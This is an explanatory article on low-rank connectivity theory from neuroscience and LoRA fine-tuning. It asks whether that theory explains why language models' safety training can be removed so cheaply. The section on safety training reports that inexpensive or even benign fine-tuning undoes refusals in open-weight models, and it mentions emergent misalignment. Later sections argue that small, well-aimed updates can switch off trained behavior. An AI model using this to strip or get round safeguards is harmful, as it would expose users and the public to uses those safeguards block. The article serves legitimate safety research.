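# What low-rank connectivity theory predicts about how fine-tuning reshapes model behavior

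## Fine-tuning, matrix rank and the question of safety training

Low-rank connectivity theory is a line of work in computational neuroscience about large networks of simulated neurons. Its central finding is that adding one matrix of very low rank, meaning one that acts on only a few directions of the network's activity, can change what the whole network does. Fine-tuning, the further training of an AI model that has already learned from a large body of data, often has the same mathematical form, with a low-rank matrix added to large fixed weights. Developers use fine-tuning to teach language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can remove that behavior surprisingly easily. Whether the neuroscience theory explains why is an open question.

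### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, often several thousand long. A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, and the grid's entries are the weights. Between matrices, the network applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without these functions, a stack of matrices could do no more than a single matrix.

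Developers set a model's weights in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. They then post-train it on much smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, mainly by fine-tuning.

Any such further training allows a simple piece of bookkeeping. Write W₀ for the base weights, the weights before the training under discussion, and ΔW for the update, the final weights minus the base weights. Then

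W = W₀ + ΔW

holds by definition. If training moves one entry of a matrix from 0.31 to 0.33, the matching entry of ΔW is 0.02. What counts as W₀ depends on the stage. For safety training it is the pretrained model, and for a customer who later adapts the finished product it is the model with safety training already in it.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight and puts no limit on the form of the update ΔW, so the update has as many numbers as the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the storage problem this creates. Each fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, meant storing another 175 billion numbers.

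### Rank and the singular value decomposition

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on. Two small matrices show the difference:

```
M = |  6   4 |        P = |  5   5 |
    | -4  -6 |            | -5  -5 |
```

The second row of P is the first row times −1, so every output is a multiple of (1, −1) and P has rank one. Neither row of M is a multiple of the other, so its outputs can point anywhere in the plane and M has rank two, the most a 2 by 2 matrix can have.

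Every rank-one matrix is the product of one column vector and one row vector. P, for instance, is the column (5, −5) times the row (1, 1). The singular value decomposition, or SVD, breaks any matrix into a sum of such rank-one pieces, ordered by strength. For M the sum has two pieces:

```
|  6   4 |     |  5   5 |     | 1  -1 |
| -4  -6 |  =  | -5  -5 |  +  | 1  -1 |
```

Each piece takes one input direction to one output direction and stretches it by a fixed factor, the singular value. M turns (1, 1) into (10, −10), which is (1, −1) stretched by 10, and turns (1, −1) into (2, 2), which is (1, 1) stretched by 2. The singular values of M are therefore 10 and 2, and its singular vectors are these input and output directions scaled to length one. The input directions are always at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

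The decomposition also shows how best to approximate a matrix with one of lower rank. In *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures*, Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) state the classical theorem that, among all matrices of rank r or less, the closest to the original keeps the r largest singular values and drops the rest. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values. For M, the best rank-one approximation is P, with a squared error of 2² = 4. The squares of M's singular values add up to 10² + 2² = 104, so one direction accounts for about 96 percent of the total.

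Trained weights almost never have singular values of exactly zero, so calling an update "low-rank" usually means that a few of its singular values are much larger than the others. The theorem measures closeness entry by entry, but a model's behavior could depend on a direction with a small singular value, so a copy that nearly matches every entry could still behave differently.

### What a rank-one update does

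Suppose the update has rank one, so that ΔW = m nᵀ, where m is a column vector and nᵀ is a vector n laid out as a row. The new matrix acts on an input x as follows:

(W₀ + m nᵀ)x = W₀x + m(n·x)

The update adds the vector m, multiplied by the dot product n·x, to the old output W₀x. The dot product is large when x points along n, zero when x is at right angles to n, and negative when x points the opposite way. So n is the read direction, along which the update measures activity, and m is the write direction, along which it adds a proportional amount.

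If P is the update, n is (1, 1) and m is (5, −5). For the input (2, 1), n·x = 3, so the update adds (15, −15). For the input (1, −1), n·x = 0, so the update adds nothing.

This selectivity is strong in a model whose vectors are 4,096 numbers long. Two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so an input that lies exactly along n triggers the update about 64 times more strongly than a random input of the same length. Real activations are far from random, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows how a rank-one change can barely affect the output for most inputs while changing it a great deal for a few.

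Rank also doesn't limit the strength of an update. Multiplying m by a hundred makes the update a hundred times larger but leaves its rank at one. Balzano and colleagues point out that the matrix after a low-rank update, W₀ + ΔW, may still have full rank.

The arithmetic above covers one matrix. The effect on later layers is harder to work out, because the added amount of m passes through nonlinear functions and more matrices. Balzano and colleagues observe that in a purely linear network, low-rank structure carries from one layer to the next in a simple way, but that nonlinear functions break this pattern. A one-direction change early in the model can become a change in many directions at the output, and we can't predict from the formula alone which behavior will shift.

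### LoRA

Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains only an added product BA, so the layer's output for an input x is W₀x + BAx. If W₀ is d × d, then B is d × r and A is r × d, so the rank of BA cannot exceed r. Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the model's behavior is unchanged. After training, a developer can add BA to W₀ and later subtract it to recover the original weights.

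*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, treats BA as a sum of r rank-one products, each a column of B times a row of A. The rows of A are the read directions and the columns of B are the write directions, so rank-one LoRA trains one of each per matrix.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in language models, has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA at rank r trains r × (4,096 + 4,096) numbers. At rank 1 that is 8,192, or one for every 2,048 entries in the matrix. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), it is 65,536, or one for every 256.

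However, "rank one" describes each matrix separately, and a model has many matrices. Thinking Machines calculate that rank-one LoRA on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, trains roughly 3 million numbers. That is a tiny share of the model, but far more than a single on/off setting.

Such small updates can work about as well as larger ones. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3 on two tasks, turning questions into database queries and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They adapted two of the matrices in each attention block, the part of a layer that moves information between words. The model scored 73.4 percent on the first task and 91.3 percent on the second at rank one, compared with 73.5 and 91.4 percent at rank 64. The result depended on which matrices they trained. When they adapted only one type of attention matrix, the model scored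 68.8 percent on the database task at rank one and 70.5 percent at rank four. They also warned that a small rank may not work for every task, such as one in a language other than the one the model learned in pretraining.

In later experiments by Thinking Machines, LoRA applied to all layers matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the data held more information than the added parameters could store. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers, even rank-one LoRA matched full fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to how little information a reward carries. About 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supply at most about 320,000 bits if each attempt yields one bit, far less than 3 million trained parameters can hold. Safety training often uses reinforcement learning too, so the same argument may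 apply there, though the experiments rewarded correct mathematics and did not measure refusals.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can score equally without being equivalent. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight matrices that each method produces and found that their singular value decompositions have very different structure. LoRA also forces the update to be low-rank, so its success shows that a low-rank update can be enough for a task, but not that full fine-tuning, which has no such constraint, would produce one.

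### Safety training and the puzzle

Safety training trains a model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. A model that refused everything would be useless, so *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) defines the aim as refusing harmful requests while staying helpful on benign ones. *GradShield* (2026) describes the standard sequence, in which developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases the reward on people's judgments of the model's answers.

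The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training as a whole "highly labour-intensive" but rates its use of computing power as only moderate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives some idea of what this labor involves. The company fine-tuned the model toward a written statement of values, and it pays crowd workers to compare answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior.

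*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes from a growing body of experiments that someone with access to a model's weights can undo its safety training through inexpensive fine-tuning, including low-rank fine-tuning. This can also happen without bad intent, as *GradShield* cites a large body of evidence that fine-tuning on harmless tasks reduces refusals.

The practical stakes are highest for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them once they are available for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names resistance to harmful fine-tuning as a key goal for such models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the goal as safeguards whose removal would take effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning, and reports that researchers have not yet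 achieved this robustly. Explaining why safeguards now take so little effort to remove would help researchers judge whether the goal is realistic.

Part of the contrast may not be surprising. Much of the work in safety training is deciding what a model should refuse and collecting judgments about its answers, and this work need not change the weights in a large or complicated way. A later update also doesn't have to reverse the earlier one entry by entry, because many different changes to the weights could produce the same loss of refusals. Neither point explains why a change confined to so few directions is enough, and there are three main views on that question.

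Low-rank theory offers one possible explanation for how fine-tuning changes a model's behavior. In this theory, a low-rank term controls a large recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself and which theorists describe through a few averages (mean-field theory). A low-rank update would control a language model in much the same way, so a few strong directions could install or remove a behavior.

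A rival explanation is that fine-tuning only steers features the model already learned in pretraining. This might also explain emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Hu and colleagues found early evidence for this view when their updates to GPT-3 amplified directions that were present but not prominent in the base weights.

Others doubt that low rank explains why safety training is fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations that don't involve rank, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and that the much larger amount of pretraining data pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior. If such explanations are right, safety training should be about as fragile under high-rank updates as under low-rank ones.

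## How a low-rank term controls a large recurrent network

In a single matrix, a rank-one update adds a multiple of m to the output only once. In a recurrent network, the output returns as input, so the same small term acts repeatedly on activity it has already changed. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, worked out how one or two such terms affect a large network whose other connections are random.

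### The network model

The model has N units, each a simplified neuron. Unit i receives a total input xᵢ and fires at the rate φ(xᵢ) = tanh(xᵢ), a function that nearly equals xᵢ for small inputs and levels off at 1 and −1 for large ones. The inputs follow the rate equation

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ) + Iᵢ

The term −xᵢ makes the effect of each input fade unless something sustains it. The sum adds up the firing of every unit j, weighted by the strength Wᵢⱼ of its connection to unit i. The term Iᵢ is input from outside the network.

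The connectivity has two parts:

W = J + m nᵀ/N

The entries of J are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation g/√N, so g sets the strength of the random part. J corresponds to the base weights W₀, and m nᵀ/N corresponds to the update ΔW. The entries of m and n are typically about 1 in size, and dividing by N keeps the added term weak. With N = 1,000 and g = 0.8, a typical random connection has a strength of about 0.025, and the rank-one term changes it by about 0.001.

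Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic note that several older methods for designing networks independently produce this form. A Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, has one rank-one term for each item it stores. A feedback loop from an output unit to the rest of the network is mathematically the same as a rank-one term.

### Why structured activity appears when the overlap passes 1

The rank-one term computes one number from the firing of the whole network,

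κ = (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ φ(xⱼ)

and adds κmᵢ to the input of each unit i. So κ is the activity along m that the term produces, and it is zero when the firing pattern has no component along n. The complication is that κ depends on the activity while the activity depends on κ. A steady state needs a value of κ that reproduces itself.

Take the case g = 0, with no random connections, and no external input. All recurrent input then points along m, and activity in every other direction fades. In a steady state xᵢ = κmᵢ, and putting this into the definition of κ gives

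κ = (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(κmⱼ)

The resting state, κ = 0, is always a solution. To see whether the network stays there, suppose κ is tiny. Then tanh(κmⱼ) is almost κmⱼ, and the right-hand side becomes κ times (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼmⱼ, which is the overlap of m and n. With an overlap of 0.5, a small pattern along m feeds back half its size and dies away, but with an overlap of 2 it feeds back twice its size and grows until the units begin to saturate.

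In the simplest example, all units have the same value of m and the same value of n. Every unit then has the same input x, and the steady states solve x = overlap × tanh(x). For an overlap of 0.5, the only solution is x = 0. For an overlap of 2, the solutions are 0 and about ±1.915. The state at 0 is unstable, so the network ends up in one of the other two, depending on where it started. For an overlap of 1.25, those two states are closer to 0, at about ±0.888.

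The same threshold holds when m and n vary from unit to unit. If their entries come from a joint bell curve with mean zero, as Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) show in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, a nonzero κ requires

1 = overlap × ⟨φ′⟩

where ⟨φ′⟩ is the slope of tanh averaged over the units. The slope is 1 at rest and smaller for any active unit. An overlap below 1 therefore leaves no solution except rest, and with an overlap above 1 the activity grows until the average slope has dropped to 1/overlap.

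The network also becomes slow near the threshold. A small pattern along m grows or shrinks at the rate overlap − 1, so at an overlap of 0.9 it takes ten times as long to fade as activity in other directions. This slowness can allow a network to average a noisy input over time.

### What the random connections change

When g is not zero, nobody can follow every connection, and the mean-field theory replaces them with averages. For zero-mean m and n, two quantities are enough to describe a steady state. One is κ, and the other is Δ, the variance of the inputs across the network:

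κ = κ × overlap × ⟨φ′⟩

Δ = g²⟨φ²⟩ + σ²κ²

Here σ² is the variance of the entries of m. The averages ⟨φ′⟩ and ⟨φ²⟩ depend on Δ, so theorists have to solve the two equations together. The first term of Δ comes from the random connections and the second from the pattern along m.

Eigenvalues show which of the two parts will dominate. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The rank-one example P in the previous section has a singular value of 10, but its eigenvalues are all zero because its write direction (5, −5) is at right angles to its read direction (1, 1). Feeding P's output back through P therefore gives zero. A recurrent network repeatedly feeds its output back through its weights, so the eigenvalues are the first thing to check.

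Applying the rank-one term m nᵀ/N to m gives m times the overlap, so the term's only eigenvalue that can be nonzero equals the overlap. When N is large, the eigenvalues of J fill a disk of radius g around zero in the complex plane. Adding the rank-one term to J leaves the disk in place and puts one more eigenvalue at the overlap, which is called an outlier if it lies outside the disk.

The resting state is stable as long as every eigenvalue has a real part below 1. If the outlier crosses 1 while g is still below 1, the network becomes unstable in one direction, close to m, and moves to one of two steady patterns with opposite signs. If the edge of the disk crosses 1 first, many random directions become unstable together and activity becomes chaotic, fluctuating irregularly without settling.

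Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic summarize this in a phase diagram with the overlap on one axis and g on the other. Where both are below 1, activity decays to rest. Increasing the overlap far enough produces steady patterns along m. Increasing g from there strengthens the random connections, which at first weakens the pattern. The random connections spread out the units' inputs, so more units reach the flat parts of tanh, the average slope falls, and κ shrinks.

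At higher g, the activity starts to fluctuate chaotically, but each unit still fluctuates around its own value in a pattern along m. The network can also still fluctuate around the opposite pattern. When g increases further, κ falls to zero and the network behaves as if the rank-one term were absent.

These boundaries depend on each other, so whether a low-rank term takes control depends on the network it joins as well as on the term itself. Active units respond less to further input, so the random disk at a steady pattern has radius g√⟨φ′²⟩, which is less than g. A strong pattern along m can therefore prevent chaos at values of g somewhat above 1. In a network that is already chaotic, a pattern can form only if overlap × ⟨φ′⟩ exceeds 1. Because the average slope ⟨φ′⟩ is below 1 in such a network, the overlap must be greater than 1.

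### How an input switches on activity along m

An external input I changes the average input of unit i to κmᵢ + Iᵢ. Suppose m and n are at right angles, so that the overlap is zero and the rank-one term does nothing at rest. For patterns with mean zero, the theory then gives

κ = (n·I/N) × ⟨φ′⟩

An input that overlaps n produces activity along m, and this activity grows with the overlap. If the input is orthogonal to n, κ stays at zero and the input passes through the network. This is the recurrent counterpart of the rule m(n·x) for a single matrix.

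A rank-one term is enough for simple discrimination. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic set n equal to the input pattern of stimulus A and m equal to the weights of an output unit. The output unit responded to A and ignored B, because the pattern for B was random and so almost at right angles to n. Individual units responded to both stimuli in varied ways, and no one could have inferred from a single unit's activity how simple the mechanism was. The random connections disturbed the output, but the error shrank in proportion to 1/√N as the number of units, N, grew.

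When m and n themselves overlap by more than 1, the network responds to input like a switch. In the earlier example, where all units are alike and the overlap is 2, a constant input h to every unit changes the equation to x = 2 tanh(x) + h. If the network starts in the lower state, at x = −1.915, raising h moves that state up until it merges with the unstable state at h ≈ 0.53 and disappears. The network then jumps to an upper state near 2.5. If the input ends, x falls only to 1.915, so the network retains a record of the input.

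Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic use such a switch to detect whether the average of a noisy signal exceeds a threshold. The overlap of m and n sets both the threshold and the time over which the network averages the signal. In their simulations, they chose an overlap that gives a threshold of 0.5.

### Why rank two is enough for a context-dependent decision

A harder task requires different responses to the same stimulus in different contexts. In context A, the network should respond to stimulus A and not to B, and in context B it should do the opposite. A single-layer feedforward network cannot solve this task.

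Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic solve the task with two rank-one terms. The first term's read direction overlaps the pattern of stimulus A, the second's overlaps the pattern of stimulus B, and both write directions overlap the weights of the same output unit. With these terms alone, the network would respond to both stimuli in every context.

The context cue is another constant input, and in each rank-one term m and n overlap along the direction of one cue. An input along that direction moves the threshold of the corresponding switch. With the cue for context A present, stimulus A pushes the first switch over its threshold and the output unit responds. With the cue for context B present, the output weights are the same but the threshold for stimulus A is higher, so the stimulus leaves the switch in its lower state.

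The same two terms also handle a version of the task in which both features are present at once and fluctuate, and the network has to ignore the irrelevant one even when it is stronger. Their overlaps are equal, which brings the network close to having a whole ring of steady states. Activity drifts slowly near this ring, and the slow drift averages out the noise.

Safety training is also meant to produce conditional behavior, and the context task shows that conditionality alone does not require a high rank. However, the designers picked the vectors by hand, and the network could easily tell the two random stimulus patterns apart. Harmful and harmless requests may be harder to separate, and the task does not show how many directions that would take.

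### When the low-rank term is correlated with the random part

So far we have assumed that the rank-one term is independent of J. A trained term is unlikely to be, because training adjusts a network that already has particular connections. Schuessler, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure*, extended the theory to a vector n that depends on J. They absorb the factor 1/N into n, so the connectivity is now J + m nᵀ and the overlap is nᵀm.

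Their starting point is the matrix determinant lemma. The determinant of a square matrix is a number that is zero exactly when the matrix sends some nonzero vector to zero, and for an invertible matrix A the lemma states that

det(A + m nᵀ) = (1 + nᵀA⁻¹m) det(A)

A number λ is an eigenvalue of J + m nᵀ if the determinant of J + m nᵀ − λ𝟙 is zero, where 𝟙 is the identity matrix. Put A = J − λ𝟙. If λ lies outside the random disk, it is not an eigenvalue of J, so det(A) is not zero and the bracket has to be:

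1 + nᵀ(J − λ𝟙)⁻¹m = 0

Taking out a factor of −λ turns this into

λ = nᵀ(𝟙 − J/λ)⁻¹m

Outside the disk the inverse expands into a series, just as 1/(1 − a) = 1 + a + a² + … for a number a between −1 and 1. The result is the outlier equation

λ = θ₀ + θ₁/λ + θ₂/λ² + … = Σₖ θₖ/λᵏ, with θₖ = nᵀJᵏm

The first term, θ₀, is the ordinary overlap. The next, θ₁, is the overlap after activity along m has passed once through the random connections, θ₂ is the overlap after two passes, and so on. If n is independent of J, a single pass turns m into a direction that has almost no overlap with n. All the later θₖ therefore vanish in a large network, so λ = θ₀, in agreement with Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic.

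A correlated rank-one term can have effects that the overlap alone would rule out. If θ₀ = 0, θ₁ = 1.5625 and the rest are zero, the equation becomes λ² = 1.5625, which puts outliers at 1.25 and −1.25 even though m and n are at right angles. If θ₁ is negative enough, the outliers form a complex pair, and when their real part exceeds 1 the network can oscillate indefinitely. An independent term would need rank two to produce such oscillations. Researchers therefore can't predict the effect of a correlated update from the update alone.

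### How small a destabilizing change can be

We can use the outlier equation to calculate how large a change the network needs. The usual measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For J this is g√N, or about 25.3 when N = 1,000 and g = 0.8. The disk then has radius 0.8, so the resting state is stable. The target for the outlier in this example is 1.25, well above the threshold of 1.

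An independent rank-one term must have nᵀm = 1.25. The norm of m nᵀ is the length of m times the length of n, which is at least nᵀm, so the norm must be at least 1.25. It equals 1.25 when m and n point the same way.

A correlated term can be smaller. For a random m, Schuessler and colleagues look for the shortest n that produces the outlier. The lemma requires n·w = 1, where

w = (λ𝟙 − J)⁻¹m = m/λ + Jm/λ² + J²m/λ³ + …

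The shortest vector that satisfies this points along w and has length 1/|w|. The terms of the series are almost at right angles to one another, and each is g/λ times as long as the one before, so the squared length of w adds up to N/(λ² − g²). Since m has length √N, the norm of the rank-one term is

‖m nᵀ‖ = √(λ² − g²)

In the example this is √(1.5625 − 0.64), or about 0.96. The ordinary overlap θ₀ is then about 0.74, which would be too weak to destabilize the network in the independent case, but here the random connections make up the difference. Fitting m to J as well could only lower the required norm.

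| Change to the network | Norm | Share of the norm of J | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rank-one term | 1.25 | 4.9% | Outlier at 1.25, rest unstable |
| Best correlated rank-one term | 0.96 | 3.8% | Outlier at 1.25, rest unstable |
| Independent random change to every entry | 1.25 | 4.9% | Disk radius grows from 0.800 to 0.801 |

The last row shows that the effect of a change depends strongly on how it is arranged. Spreading the same norm over independent random changes to all million connections has almost no effect. The added matrix would need a norm of about 19, or 75 percent of the norm of J, to bring the edge of the disk to 1 this way.

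The required norm of the rank-one term does not depend on the number of units N, while the norm of the random part J grows as √N. With 10,000 units, the norm of the independent rank-one term is 1.6 percent of the norm of J.

Part of this sensitivity comes from the base network. A larger g lowers √(λ² − g²), so a network closer to its own instability needs a smaller low-rank term. With g = 0.2 and the same target, the best correlated term would have a norm of 1.23, so correlation would barely reduce the norm required. These figures apply to eigenvalues, while the singular values that researchers usually measure in language models have a separate threshold.

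### Several outliers and competing states

One rank-one term can produce several outliers if n has the right correlations with J, but the price rises quickly. Schuessler and colleagues found that the norm of the smallest such term grows roughly as

‖m nᵀ‖ ~ g × (|λ₁|/g) × (|λ₂|/g) × …

with one factor for each outlier. Every factor is larger than 1, so the growth is exponential in the number of outliers. They calculated the cases of one and two outliers exactly and checked larger numbers by simulation.

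In their test, again with N = 1,000 and g = 0.8, the targets were 1.5, 1.75, 2 and so on. The required norms work out at about 1.3 for one outlier, 3.2 for two, 8.2 for three, 23 for four and 72 for five. At five outliers, the rank-one term, which is supposed to be small, is almost three times as large as the random part. Five independent rank-one terms with one outlier each would have a combined norm of only about 4.5. A small change along a single direction can therefore add one new state, but adding several that way requires a much larger change. A modest increase in rank avoids most of that growth in norm.

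The outliers also determine where the network can settle. For Gaussian vectors, Schuessler and colleagues show that each real outlier λ above 1 has its own pair of steady states, at which 1/⟨φ′⟩ = λ. Only the largest outlier's pair is stable.

Suppose a network has settled into a state that belongs to an outlier eigenvalue at 1.5, and someone adds a second, independent rank-one term with an outlier at 2. At the old state, a small push in the new direction feeds back at 2/1.5, or about 1.33, times its size, so the old state becomes unstable and the network moves to a new one. The first term remains unchanged in the connectivity, and subtracting the second would make the old state stable again. In this model, a later change can therefore switch off the effect of an earlier change without undoing the earlier change itself.

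### Several populations and missing connections

The rule that only one pair of states is stable assumes that all units belong to one statistical population. Beiran and colleagues show that raising the rank of such a network, if it has no random connections, never gives more than two stable steady states, although it can produce a lasting oscillation or, with equal eigenvalues, a continuous ring of states. They then divide the units into several populations, each with its own statistics for m and n.

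A rank-one network with two populations of units can be stable both at rest and when active. Suppose half the units contribute an overlap of −4 and saturate early, while the other half contribute 5 and saturate late. At rest the combined overlap is (−4 + 5)/2 = 0.5, so small disturbances fade. A large disturbance saturates the first half, so its contribution drops toward zero and the feedback approaches 5/2 = 2.5, which is enough to sustain a pattern along m. This network has three stable states, and adding populations can create more.

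With enough populations, a network of rank R can approximate any dynamical system in R variables over a limited range. The proof does not establish how many populations a given system requires. The rank sets the number of variables that describe the collective activity, and the populations shape how those variables change over time. A low-rank update can therefore have complicated effects if the units it acts on differ enough in how they respond.

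Brain networks are also sparse, meaning that most pairs of neurons are not connected. Herbert and Ostojic (2022), in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, deleted a random fraction s of the entries of a rank-one matrix. The sparse matrix generally has full rank, but its eigenvalues still consist of a disk and one outlier. Deleting the entries multiplies the outlier, originally equal to the overlap, by (1 − s). With an overlap of 4, removing half the connections reduces the outlier to 2, and the network loses its structured activity only when about three quarters of the connections are removed.

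Herbert and Ostojic found the same phase diagram, with the deletions acting as the random part. A network of 2,000 units still performed the noisy detection task after they removed 90 percent of its connections, provided the outlier stayed outside the disk. To keep the decision threshold in place, they had to raise the overlap to compensate for the deletions.

Responses to outside inputs were less robust. Activity along m faded toward zero as connections were removed, whereas adding random connections had left it intact. The study is useful beyond neuroscience because it shows that a single direction can govern a network's behavior even when the connectivity matrix has full rank.

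### What the theory assumes

The mean-field results are exact only for an infinitely large network. In finite networks, the outliers deviate from their predicted positions by amounts that shrink as 1/√N, or roughly 3 percent at N = 1,000. Finite size also changes some predictions qualitatively. In the rank-two network, for example, the continuous ring of states breaks up into a few steady states with slow movement between them.

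The low-rank term also has to be weak, with entries that scale as 1/N, while those of the random part scale as 1/√N. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic point out that training methods based on feedback loops may violate this condition, and that these methods also correlate the low-rank and random parts. In their ongoing work, however, the theory still described networks trained to hold a constant output.

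Activity also depends on the inputs, which are few and smooth in the original theory. Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied noisy inputs in a simpler, linear network. When all units shared one source of noise, activity stayed in the plane of m and the input, as before. When each unit had its own noise, activity spread over many dimensions and its correlations depended on n as well as m. Traces of both vectors could then be found from recordings of activity alone, whereas at most m could be found when the noise was shared.

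The most demanding assumption is that the connections have known statistics. The entries of J are independent and share one variance, and the entries of m and n are normally distributed. Schuessler and colleagues let n depend on J but still require normal distributions. They cite an earlier study of trained networks without that requirement, which found several stable states where their own theory allows one pair.

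Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic conjecture that a low-rank approximation of a trained network's connectivity will often explain its behavior, but say the exact conditions remain to be established. A language model's pretrained weights are not random, and fine-tuning fits an update to those particular weights, so the correlated case is the closer match. Researchers would then have to measure the values of θₖ on the actual weights, because no single number like g would determine them.

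## Why training these networks produces low-rank changes

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic chose their low-rank terms by hand, so their work doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce anything similar. LoRA cannot show this either, because it forces the update to have low rank. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent neural networks (RNNs) in which every connection was free to change, and measured the rank of the resulting changes.

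### Training without a rank limit

Each network had 256 tanh units and obeyed the rate equation of the previous section. Its base weights W₀ were random, with g setting their strength. The researchers used three tasks from neuroscience:

| Task | What the network has to report | Inputs | Outputs | Rank needed when g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | The sign of the latest pulse on each of two channels | 2 | 2 | 2 |
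| Context-dependent decision | Whether the relevant one of two noisy signals was positive or negative on average | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Delayed comparison | Which of two pulses, some time apart, was larger | 1 | 2 | 6 |

To find out how much of the update a network used, they replaced ΔW with its best approximation of a given rank and left W₀ unchanged. The last column gives the rank at which the error vanished in networks that started with no connections. The number of inputs and outputs does not predict this rank, since the comparison task has the fewest inputs and outputs but needs the highest rank.

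The functional rank here is the smallest rank at which the error fell below 5 percent of its initial value. For networks with random base weights, its average over repeated runs stayed between 2 and 10 on all three tasks, out of a possible 256. It rose with g on the flip-flop task and changed less on the other two.

The updates were also small compared with W₀. Their norm stayed the same in larger networks. As g increased, the norm shrank and training became faster, until g was so large that activity turned chaotic.

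If a smaller update is enough when W₀ is stronger, W₀ presumably amplifies the update's effect. Schuessler and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the entries of W₀ after training while keeping ΔW unchanged, which preserved the statistics of W₀ but removed its relation to the update. Performance fell sharply on all three tasks, except where W₀ had been very weak. A trained update therefore depends on the particular W₀ it was trained with, as in the correlated case of the previous section.

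### A network simple enough to solve

To explain these results, Schuessler and colleagues studied a linear network with one input and one output. A constant input enters through a vector u, a vector w reads out the activity, and the output z has to reach a target ẑ. Training changes only the recurrent weights W. Both u and w are random unit vectors and are nearly orthogonal.

Leaving out a scaling factor, the activity settles where x = Wx + u, so x = (I − W)⁻¹u and the output is

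z = wᵀ(I − W)⁻¹u

Write R = (I − W₀)⁻¹ for the inverse before training. When g is below 1, it expands into the series

R = I + W₀ + W₀² + …

As in the outlier equation, each further term adds one more pass through the base weights. The output starts at wᵀRu, which is close to zero because u and w are unrelated.

Now change the weights by a small matrix E. To first order the output changes by

wᵀR E R u = (Rᵀw)ᵀ E (Ru)

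Of all matrices E with a given norm, the one that raises the output most is proportional to the column Rᵀw times the row (Ru)ᵀ. Gradient descent moves in this direction at a speed proportional to the remaining error, which is ẑ at the start. If τ is the training time, meaning the number of steps times the learning rate, the first-order update is

ΔW ≈ τẑ Rᵀw uᵀRᵀ

This update has rank one even though W₀ has full rank. Its read direction, Ru, is the activity that the input already produces in the untrained network. Its write direction, Rᵀw, is the pattern that changes the output most after activity circulates through the base weights. The update is low-rank here because the task has a single input and a single output.

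### How the base weights amplify the update

In a large network, Ru and Rᵀw both have the squared length

β = 1/(1 − g²)

The norm of the update therefore grows as τẑβ. Substituting the update into the output formula gives z = τẑβ², with one factor of β from the input side and one from the output side. The output reaches its target when τ = 1/β² = (1 − g²)², and the norm of the update is then ẑ(1 − g²).

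For g = 0.6, β is 1.5625. Training takes 0.41 times as long as at g = 0, and the norm of the update is 0.64 times as large. Simulations with 1,024 units agreed well with both scalings.

In the shuffle test, rearranging W₀ means that the vectors Ru and Rᵀw no longer match how activity circulates, so both factors of β in the output become 1. The output drops from ẑ to ẑ/β², or 0.41ẑ, leaving an error of 59 percent of the target. Since the loss is the square of the error, about 35 percent of the initial loss returns. In general, this fraction is g⁴(2 − g²)². The simulated networks followed this pattern, but the numbers differed noticeably, especially for the larger of the two targets.

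A complete shuffle changes a model much more than fine-tuning does, but we can extend the calculation to smaller changes. Suppose every connection changes randomly, but the entries keep the same variance and have a correlation of 0.99 with their old values. The norm of this change is about 14 percent of the norm of W₀. One factor of β at each end becomes 1/(1 − 0.99g²), and for g = 0.6 the output falls by only about 1 percent.

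In a network of 1,024 units with a target of 0.5, that random change has a norm of about 2.7. The learned update has a norm of about 0.32, and subtracting it removes the output. In this model, a trained behavior can survive a large random change but not a much smaller one in the right direction. Safety training could be fragile in the same way, although a refusal is much more complex than a single linear output.

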